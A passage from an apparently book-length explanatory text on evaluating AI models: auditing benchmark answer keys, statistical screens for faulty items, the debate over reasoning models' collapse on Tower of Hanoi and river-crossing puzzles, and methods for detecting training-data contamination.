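Finding the faulty items recovers much more than estimating how many there are. If the tester finds that four of the six failures were on items with wrong keys and drops those items, the model has 34 correct answers out of 36, and the ratio rises to about 95,000.

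## Checking an answer key

A tester who looks for faulty items only among those a model failed, with the model's answer in view, can usually find some reason to excuse the answer, so a careless search adds new errors. Auditors can guard against this by following fixed steps.

### The steps of an audit

1. Choose the items to review. A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate in the whole benchmark, because it includes items the model passed as well as items it failed.
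2. Have at least two people solve each item separately, without seeing the key or any model's answer.
3. Compare their answers with the key and the recorded marks, and assign each fault to the item, the grader or the model.
4. Repair the faulty items, or exclude them if no repair is defensible.
5. Score every model again on the final set, and report its old score on those same items next to the new one.
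6. Publish each change with the reason for it.

The second step matters because someone who has seen the key may read the question in whatever way produces that answer.

For the third step, Ansari and colleagues use a fixed order. The auditor first checks whether the question is well posed and its reference answer correct. If not, the item is at fault, whatever the model wrote. The auditor checks the model's answer only if the item is sound. If that answer is correct, the grader made the error, and otherwise the model did.

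One physics question in HLE asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars, and the key gives −√2. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't be negative and the item is at fault. Truong and colleagues give an example of a grader error, in which the marking program accepted $7 but rejected $7.00 for a GSM8K problem about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars. In another HLE question, the model was wrong. The question asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly found to be 48, 16 and 128, but it then added their reciprocals instead.

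A repair should change as little as possible. One question about magnetism didn't specify which of two common spin conventions it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the reviewer added one of them to the question. Zhai and colleagues, who repaired HLE, had two teams of experts propose corrections separately before their own experts settled the final version. They passed 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain rather than force a verdict, noting the kind of expert each of those needs.

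### Screening for suspects

Experts are slow and expensive, so an auditor with thousands of items can start with a statistical screen, which needs only a record of which models got which items right. For example, when the base-9 version of Natalia's sum has the faulty key of 72, strong models answer 73 and are marked wrong, while weak models that answer 72 are marked right. On a sound item, strong models are marked right more often than weak ones.

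Truong and colleagues turn this into a method. They assume that a model's total score sums up its ability, which implies a formula known as the Rasch model:

P(model i is right on item j) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model is therefore more likely to be right on every item, so across many models, success on one item can't correlate negatively with success on another. An item whose correlations with the rest are unusually low or negative may have a wrong answer in the key.

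Experts checked the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. On GSM8K, the expert also found 16 faulty items that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. But this percentage doesn't measure how many faulty items the screen overlooks. The method also needs many different models; Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations. Its assumption fails if a benchmark measures several unrelated abilities, and a sound item can then look faulty.

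Land and Bikel use a more flexible curve from item response theory, the branch of statistics that the Rasch model belongs to:

P(right) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The success rate is near c for very weak models and near d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the d = 0 curve fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones, and the item is suspect.

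In a test with 114 models and about 21,000 items, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspect items had wrong labels, excluding items with no clear answer. Human review of so many items was impractical, so the figure measures agreement with another strong model. The extra mathematics added little at the top of the list, since simply ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key reached 91.5%.

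Land and Bikel point out that if strong models converge on the same tempting wrong answer, the screen can't distinguish that item from one with a wrong key. This is a problem for anyone investigating whether models share a misunderstanding, because the screen will list the best evidence of one among the suspected label errors. People can use the screen to decide which items to check first, but they still have to check them.

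### The audit of six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers to review text-only questions from six benchmarks. The table gives their verdicts on apparent failures and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts per question (five for the first CritPt score).

| Benchmark | Label errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
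|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

The first three benchmarks draw on public sources. Reviewers examined 152 cases from these benchmarks and found that 148 were label or grader errors and only four were model errors. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules for marking, and most of the errors on both were grader errors. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and scored zero because the answer key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

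Subject experts wrote the other three benchmarks, and most of the problems there were in the items themselves. Ansari and colleagues couldn't count grader errors for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt because they didn't have the original graders' marks for each question.

They conclude that current benchmarks substantially understate how well leading models solve well-posed physics problems. They don't extend this conclusion to research. The AI agents they tested on several open problems in theoretical physics fully solved none.

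### How far to trust the corrected scores

The rise on HLE-Physics calls for caution because reviewers saw only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on all five attempts. They removed 86 of these as faulty. They didn't review the 104 questions it had passed, some of which may be faulty too. The selection was similar on PHYBench. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, any question with at least one failed attempt went to review.

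One-sided auditing like this inflates a score. For example, a test might have 100 items, 10 of them flawed, and a model might get 72 of the 90 sound items right and match the key on 3 of the flawed ones by luck.

Raw score: 75/100 = 75%
After removing only the 7 flawed failures: 75/93 = 80.6%
After removing all 10 flawed items: 72/90 = 80%

The bias here is only 0.6 points because the model matched few of the faulty keys. If it had matched 8 of them, the one-sided score would be 80/98, or 81.6%, but the correct figure would still be 80%. The effect on HLE-Physics is probably also modest. If 10 of the 104 unreviewed questions were flawed, removing them would lower the 78.7% figure by about two points at most.

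A larger concern is that the scores before and after the audit cover different sets of questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, and 78.7% on 116 questions is about 91. The model therefore got no more answers right after the audit, and its score rose only because there were fewer questions. That is legitimate if the 86 removed questions were faulty. But removing any 86 questions that the model always failed would have had the same effect, so the evidence that these were faulty has to come from the reviewers, not from the new score.

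The reviewers, all physics PhD students, saw the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model, and a third reviewer decided. Even if all 13 questions had been wrongly removed and the model had failed every one, its score would be about 71%, still far above 47.3%. This calculation doesn't account for mistakes that both reviewers took from the same AI-written review.

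The choice of questions may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over its competitors. Before the audit, it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.25 points on HLE-Physics, and afterwards by 3 points. The audit removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but kept any that it had passed and Fable had failed, and these still count against Fable.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions about the theory of solids and liquids, provides a cleaner comparison. Reviewers examined all 50 questions, regardless of the model's answers, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They repaired 29 questions and excluded only one, and the same AI judge marked the answers before and after these changes. The model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or about 12 more correct answers on nearly the same set. However, only one reviewer checked each question, and adding an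 assumption to a question can make it easier as well as clearer.

On CritPt, most of the gap appeared before anyone repaired a question. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on 70 questions, but Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on 56 of them in their original wording. Dropping 14 questions can't explain the difference, because even if all the correct answers behind the first score had been among the 56, that score would have risen only to about 40%. The official answers are private, so the reviewers derived their own, perhaps sometimes with AI tools, which the protocol allowed. Either the official answers and grader marked many correct responses wrong, or some of the reviewers' answers share the model's errors. Ansari and colleagues also gave the model tools such as code execution, which may have helped. Anthropic obtained separate corrections to 31 CritPt questions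 and reported 88.4% for a newer model, which supports the explanation that the official grading was at fault, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

The original scores were evidently much too low, but the size of the correction is less certain. The failures that remain after the correction are the most useful result for a sceptic. GPT-5.6-Sol got fewer than two of its four attempts right on 45 of the corrected questions. One of these is about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points. That rule applies only to the fragments' positions at the same instant, and they can land at different times. Failures like this are better evidence about the model's reasoning than the hundreds that the original graders recorded.

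### Other audits

Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. The research organization Epoch AI runs it, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch released a second version in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The earlier formula predicts this if the models matched the faulty keys about equally often.

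On HLE-Verified, the repaired version of HLE, scores on the full set rose by roughly 8 to 12 points, and the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' main comparison kept their order, except that one tie broke. On just the items with a revised question or answer, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Scores on those items rose about four times as much as on the full set, which suggests that about a quarter of the scored items were revised in this way. The 1,143 revisions make up a larger share because they include items where only the worked explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect scores.

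FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, had reached a similar figure for part of the same benchmark. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports the company's finding that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they included one in their comparison. A competitor could easily favour its own product in an audit, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, close to the bottom of the range, so the scores show no sign of favouritism.

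OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in February 2026. The key to each task is a set of automatic tests that the model's code must pass. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined had tests that reject correct code. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the audit establishes only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. FrontierMath's 42%, however, is a share of the whole set. SWE-bench Verified had these faults even though people had already checked it once. Ansari and colleagues cite this audit and OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, as finding further defects in such benchmarks.

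### Models as auditors

AI systems now do much of the searching for errors, and they find some that people miss. When mathematicians gave a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second review, they found errors in about 1 in 20, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. That review led to changes in 42% of the problems. The three figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of error, but the first reviewers clearly missed many.

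Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 items of GSM8K using the answer key and several models' responses. About 30 items were faulty, nearly all because of the grader. They report that o1 identified faulty items with 98% precision. With only about 30 faulty items to find, a single false alarm would bring precision below 97%, so 98% is more likely the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct. The result is good either way, but grader errors such as treating $7.00 and $7 as different answers are also the easiest kind to recognize.

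It is circular to audit an answer key with a model that is being tested on it. Suppose models A and B each get 90 of 100 items right and fail on different ones, and the key is correct on all 100. A audits the key and objects to it on the ten items it failed. The human reviewers wrongly accept three of its objections and change the key to A's answers. A now scores 93 and B scores 87, although neither model has changed. Excluding the three items instead would distort the scores less, since A would score 92.8% and B 89.7%. But A would still score higher than B, which is just as good.

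An auditing model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4, which had supplied their verdicts, from the panel of models behind their screen, the ranking of suspect items hardly changed. They note that this doesn't rule out a bias shared by the whole panel. A more direct check is to give the auditing model some items that experts have confirmed as sound and count how often it objects. The human reviewer should also solve the item before reading the model's objection.

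A person can check some objections without trusting whoever raised them. For example, anyone can see that a ratio of two positive numbers can't be −√2. An auditor should therefore ask a model for a reason that a person can check, rather than a verdict.

### Proof checkers and simulators

A proof checker takes this idea further by checking every step of an argument automatically. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were unsolved, so nobody could write a conventional answer key. Instead, a model must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program accepts it only if each step follows. The program applies the same check even if the proof's author helped build the test.

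The problem still has to be translated into Lean correctly, and a mistake there can turn a hard problem into an easy one. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different. An earlier project had translated 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch had an AI system translate the other 18. They passed Epoch's first review, but its staff are not Lean experts and are looking for outside reviewers. Lean itself surely has bugs, though Epoch expects them to cause very few false passes.

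In this design, a failure is much weaker evidence than a pass, because a model may find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget of $300 per problem. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a deep result that the Lean library lacked. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, and five with further attempts and larger budgets. The official score of 3% is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do, although each accepted proof is strong evidence that it found a solution.

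Simulators do the same job for puzzles and games. The tester writes the rules as a program, which plays through the model's moves and checks whether they reach the goal. Any valid solution passes, so the tester doesn't have to list them all. But the program may enforce a rule that was missing from the question, much as a programming test can reject correct code. The tester can catch many such faults by first running a known solution through the simulator. This also checks that the puzzle can be solved, because a simulator will fail every answer to an impossible one. That happened in a well-known test that used river-crossing puzzles.

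## What a failure shows

The impossible river crossings are part of the best-known dispute about what a model's failure means. It began when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models solve small puzzles but fail completely on larger ones with the same rules. They concluded that the models don't develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity. Critics replied the same month that the test was at fault.

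### The puzzles and the collapse

The study used four puzzles that a tester can enlarge without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, using a third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
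| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also ran o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves and accepted solutions longer than necessary.

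Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model scored about zero on large ones. Claude with reasoning nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Two other findings suggested that the collapse reflected more than ordinary difficulty. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then began to shorten near the point of collapse, even though most were far below the token limit. When the prompt included an algorithm for Hanoi, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a method should take much less computation than finding one.

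### Checking the assumptions

As Duhem's argument implies, these failures count against the models' reasoning only if several auxiliary assumptions hold. One is that every puzzle has a solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three, but the original study included such puzzles and marked every answer to them wrong. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus.

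In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that their conclusion still holds because the models already collapsed at three pairs. That reply is fair, since the three-pair puzzle has a solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with solvable crossings only. A boat for k people can get n pairs across if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per setting, reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size used in the three-pair puzzle that the Apple team's models had failed.

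The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple routine solves the puzzle. Two complete pairs cross, one pair rows back, and repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule can't be broken. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the routine doesn't work because the boat can't hold two pairs.

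Another assumption is that a full answer fits within 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a Hanoi solution takes some 2,550 tokens with 8 disks, 41,000 with 12 and 82,000 with 13. The limit therefore can't explain failures at 8 disks. It could explain some at 12, because a model that writes the list of moves once in its trace and again in its answer needs 82,000 tokens. Lawsen first calculated that the space would run out at 6 or 7 disks, which would have explained the collapse, but wrongly assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen's corrected figure is 12 or 13 disks.

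Lawsen then suggested that models stop early because the answer is getting long, and cited a run in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". But this doesn't explain the wrong moves that the Apple team found with its simulator early in the answers. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures by requesting only a few moves at a time. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, which counts against length as the main cause. But the test also required the model to work out how to continue from a half-finished position, which may be harder than continuing a pattern it has just written.

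The instructions must also match the grading criteria. In Blocks World, the original prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, but the simulator also accepted longer ones. A model that followed the prompt could have wasted effort on a requirement that earned no credit. The revised paper's prompt removes this requirement.

The most disputed assumption is that writing out every move measures reasoning. Lawsen instead asked four models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard solutions are probably in the training data. The objection is reasonable, because the usual program is a few lines long and the same for three disks as for 15. Lawsen's test shows that the models can state the method,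 perhaps from memory, but not that they can carry it out.

### No algorithm, or rare slips

Suppose a model follows the right algorithm and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It solves the puzzle only if every move is right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.999²⁵⁵ ≈ 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 2% |

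At 12 disks, this model would fail all 25 attempts about 66% of the time. A model with no algorithm would certainly fail all 25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.66, or about 1.5, so a score of zero at that size is only weak evidence that a model has no algorithm rather than that it follows one with rare slips.

A constant slip rate doesn't fit the whole curve, however. If Claude solved five disks 95% of the time, at the same slip rate it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. Slips could become more frequent as the answer gets longer, so this drop doesn't necessarily support the Apple team.

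That is the explanation in Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. To write each token, a language model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, and it does this slightly inaccurately. Raju and Netrapalli propose that these small inaccuracies add up over a long text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, the chance of completing c moves without an error is

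accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r is a noise rate. The next table compares this formula with constant slips, with both set to give 50% at eight disks.

| Disks | Constant slips | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | over 99% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 6% | 4% |

Accumulating noise produces near-perfect scores followed by a sharp drop, much like the collapse. To test this explanation, Raju and Netrapalli gave three reasoning models an explicit rule for choosing each disk and numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve given by their formula. This weakens the inference that a model lacks the algorithm because its accuracy suddenly collapses. It is weaker evidence that accumulating noise is the cause, because the full formula has two adjustable numbers for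 each model and task and could fit many smooth declines. Netrapalli also works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

### Longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then a series of words whose numbers the models had to look up and add to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but without reasoning traces, even the best model in this experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Failure on a long task therefore doesn't imply that the model lacks a plan.

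Sinha and colleagues also derive how far a model can get before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, if each step is right with constant probability p:

number of steps ≈ ln(s)/ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. A small gain in accuracy can therefore look like a large improvement in reasoning. In one continuous response, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

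When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, ordinary models made more errors afterwards. The reasoning models they tested did not, so this effect probably doesn't explain why reasoning models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues argue from the many correct moves these models made before collapsing that they had the right plan. That is plausible, but a model could also have memorized the opening moves.

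The most striking result on long tasks comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and sampled each move until one answer was three votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

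1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong choice is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% over the whole puzzle. Without voting, a perfect run would be practically impossible.

The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, so bigger puzzles didn't make individual moves harder. But the model and its harness succeeded together, because the harness stored the position and counted the votes. The prompt also included the strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found it.

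*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine puzzles and to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It attributes the collapse on Hanoi to local errors that compound once a solution is too long for the model to keep track of. If that is right, newer models still have the problem, but the collapse isn't evidence that they lack the algorithm.

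### What slips don't explain

Rare slips can't account for failures on short puzzles. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 11-move river crossing with three pairs about 90% of the time, but Claude typically made its first mistake by move 4. In one trace for an easier crossing, with two pairs, Claude rejected legal positions and then accepted a plan that leaves an actor with the rival agent. It was misapplying the rule rather than losing its place in a long list. Gemini's success suggests that this is a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

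Checker Jumping is similar, because models collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves. Providing an algorithm didn't help here either, but the algorithm was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has a lot of searching to do. Only the Hanoi result therefore tests whether models can carry out known steps. If a model already knew the method for Hanoi and failed because of rare slips, giving it the algorithm would not be expected to improve its results.

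Slips also don't explain why the traces got shorter. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop in tokens per request on the hardest Hanoi puzzles, and suggest that the model in effect recognizes a task as beyond it. Another possibility is that it switches from checking moves to writing out a familiar pattern. Token counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Claude also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. This odd result is weaker evidence, because chance alone would often produce it. If the model makes a mistake about once in a hundred moves, its first will come before move 50 in about 40% of runs and after move 100 in about 37%.

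### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from the use of that knowledge (performance), which also depends on memory and attention. The distinction applies to other abilities too. Someone who knows long multiplication will probably make a mistake when multiplying two 30-digit numbers by hand, but we don't conclude they can't multiply. Similarly, a model might know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still fail to write 1,023 correct moves.

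A defender of a model's competence can always excuse a failure by saying that the answer was too long, the wording unfamiliar or the prompt badly chosen, or, if none of these fits, that the model slipped. But if no failure can count against a claim of competence, the claim can't be used to predict what the model will do. Defending the claim after a failure therefore requires evidence from outside the failed run, such as success on the same task with shorter answers.

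The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a criterion for judging changes that save a theory from a failed prediction. Such a change should also predict something new, and at least some of its new predictions should turn out to be true. He called a series of changes that meet this criterion progressive, and a series that only accommodates failures degenerating. Postulating Neptune met the criterion, but postulating Vulcan did not because no such planet was there.

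By this criterion, the defenders' explanation based on answer length did badly. After the corrected arithmetic showed that the answers fit within the models' actual limit, Lawsen proposed instead that the models act as if they had a lower one. If so, asking for a few moves at a time should restore success, but in the replication it didn't.

The explanation in terms of slips did better. It predicts that correcting errors at each move will let even a weak model go far beyond the point of collapse, which is what Meyerson and colleagues found. Raju and Netrapalli also rescued their theory in a way Lakatos would have approved of. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and they suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, forcing it to use one method should make the formula work, and it did when they tried it.

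Critics suggested that the collapse came from the random choice of tokens, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran DeepSeek-R1 in a mode that always picks the most probable token. If the critics were right, the collapse should have disappeared, but it remained, and on Hanoi it came slightly earlier. This was a risky test, and it ruled out random token choice as the explanation. It did not rule out accumulated noise, which can make the wrong token the most probable one.

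"The Illusion of Thinking" suggested that models fail at river-crossing puzzles because examples with many pairs are rare on the web. If so, models should do worse with more pairs, but Gemini handled 100 pairs better than five. This may be because the larger puzzle used a boat that holds four, which allows an easy routine. A fair test would need large crossings without such a shortcut.

### A procedure for reading a failure

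A tester can apply these lessons in a fixed order, starting with the assumptions that are cheapest to check.

1. Confirm the item. Run a known solution through the simulator. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids impossible puzzles by using only Hanoi, which is solvable at every size.
2. Confirm the grader. Read a sample of the rejected answers and find the wrong move in each, as in an audit of an answer key.
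3. Confirm the room to answer. Calculate the length of a full solution, allow for the trace as well, and separate the runs that broke off from those that contain a wrong move.
4. Confirm the instructions. They should ask for exactly what the grader checks.
5. Repeat the test. Even 25 failures in 25 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.
6. Change one assumption at a time, and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. For example, *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy and asks for the position after every move, which separates choosing a wrong move from recording its result wrongly.
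7. Revise the claim, keeping only what the remaining failures refute.

After the last step, the Apple study still refutes two narrower claims, that the reasoning models it tested could reliably write out a correct ten-disk Hanoi solution in one attempt and that they could reliably plan a river crossing for three pairs. The river-crossing failure is better evidence of poor reasoning because that puzzle is much shorter, so neither the token limit nor rare slips can explain it.

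## What a success shows when the system is opaque

Interpreting a success requires auxiliary assumptions, just as interpreting a failure does. The most important is that the model had no stored answer to the problem, and outsiders can rarely check this. That difficulty is one of Mossel's reasons for thinking that published claims of machine reasoning fail Popper's standard.

### The refutability gap

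Besides private data and constantly changing models, Mossel criticizes how researchers report discoveries they credit to a model. They generally don't publish the conversation that led to the discovery, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the scientists' prompts. Even the transcript of one chat may not be enough, because many chatbots carry over summaries of earlier chats. Researchers also seldom report failed attempts. If a team tries a hundred problems and announces only the one that the model solved, readers will overestimate the model.

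Mossel wants four things to be public:

1. the training algorithm
2. the training data, with an effective tool for searching it
3. the resulting model
4. the full transcript of the interaction with it

The companies behind the best-known models keep at least the first two private, so by this standard nobody can make a properly refutable claim about those models.

That goes too far, because a claim can be refutable even if outsiders lack the means to refute it. The claim "The model found this proof without having seen it" would be false if the training data contained the proof. The developer could search the data for it, and outsiders could do the same if the data leaked. Outsiders have good reason to withhold belief until someone checks, but the claim is still falsifiable in Popper's sense because it rules out something definite.

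Some claims can also be tested without the training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the benchmark of open problems with machine-checked proofs discussed earlier. The paper starts from complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao that closely resemble Mossel's, and the benchmark's design answers most of them. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the 68 problems in advance, published the harness, allowed no human guidance and reported every result, including GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures and those of four other models that solved nothing. Nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 problems when the benchmark was made, so GPT-6 Astra can't have copied its two official solutions.

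The test therefore had a real chance of refuting the claim that this model can settle some open problems on its own, and the model passed. Yet the model was an unreleased version trained on private data, so the test met almost none of Mossel's requirements. His criticism applies to many announcements of discoveries, but a test can be good without full disclosure.

The proofs don't show how new their ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture six times, and on a first look the disproofs seem to contain three distinct arguments. This is a little evidence that it wasn't reciting a single stored argument, since a model doing that should keep producing the same one. But it could still have combined several known techniques in different ways.

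### From exact copies to similar problems

Contamination is easiest to recognise when the training data contain a test item word for word. But a model can also benefit from a paraphrase, or from a different problem with the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained the same task with different wording and different code.

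Spiesberger and colleagues could look for such duplicates because they studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the initial training text and all the data from later stages, and had an AI model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The usual filters mostly match strings of text, and none of those tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

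To measure the effect, the team trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The team estimated that duplicates naturally make up about 4 in 10,000 training examples. At that rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve.

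This is the muscle memory that Nwadike and colleagues warned about, and it means contamination can raise a model's score on items it has never seen. The size of the effect is less certain. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control benchmark for MuSR, so a modest improvement in general ability might not have shown up there. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, which may have taught Olmo 3 to write out useful steps.

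### Detecting contamination from outside

When the training data are private, a tester has to infer contamination from how the model behaves. A popular method is to give the model the first part of a test item and check whether it can complete the rest. When one of Alibaba's Qwen models was given the first 60% of the words of each problem in a selection from MATH, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems.

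Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this method goes wrong by testing seven models on 60 recent competition problems. When shown 60% of each problem, no model reproduced an ending exactly. When shown 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% of cases on the problems published after all seven models. Many of these problems end with a request like "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem.

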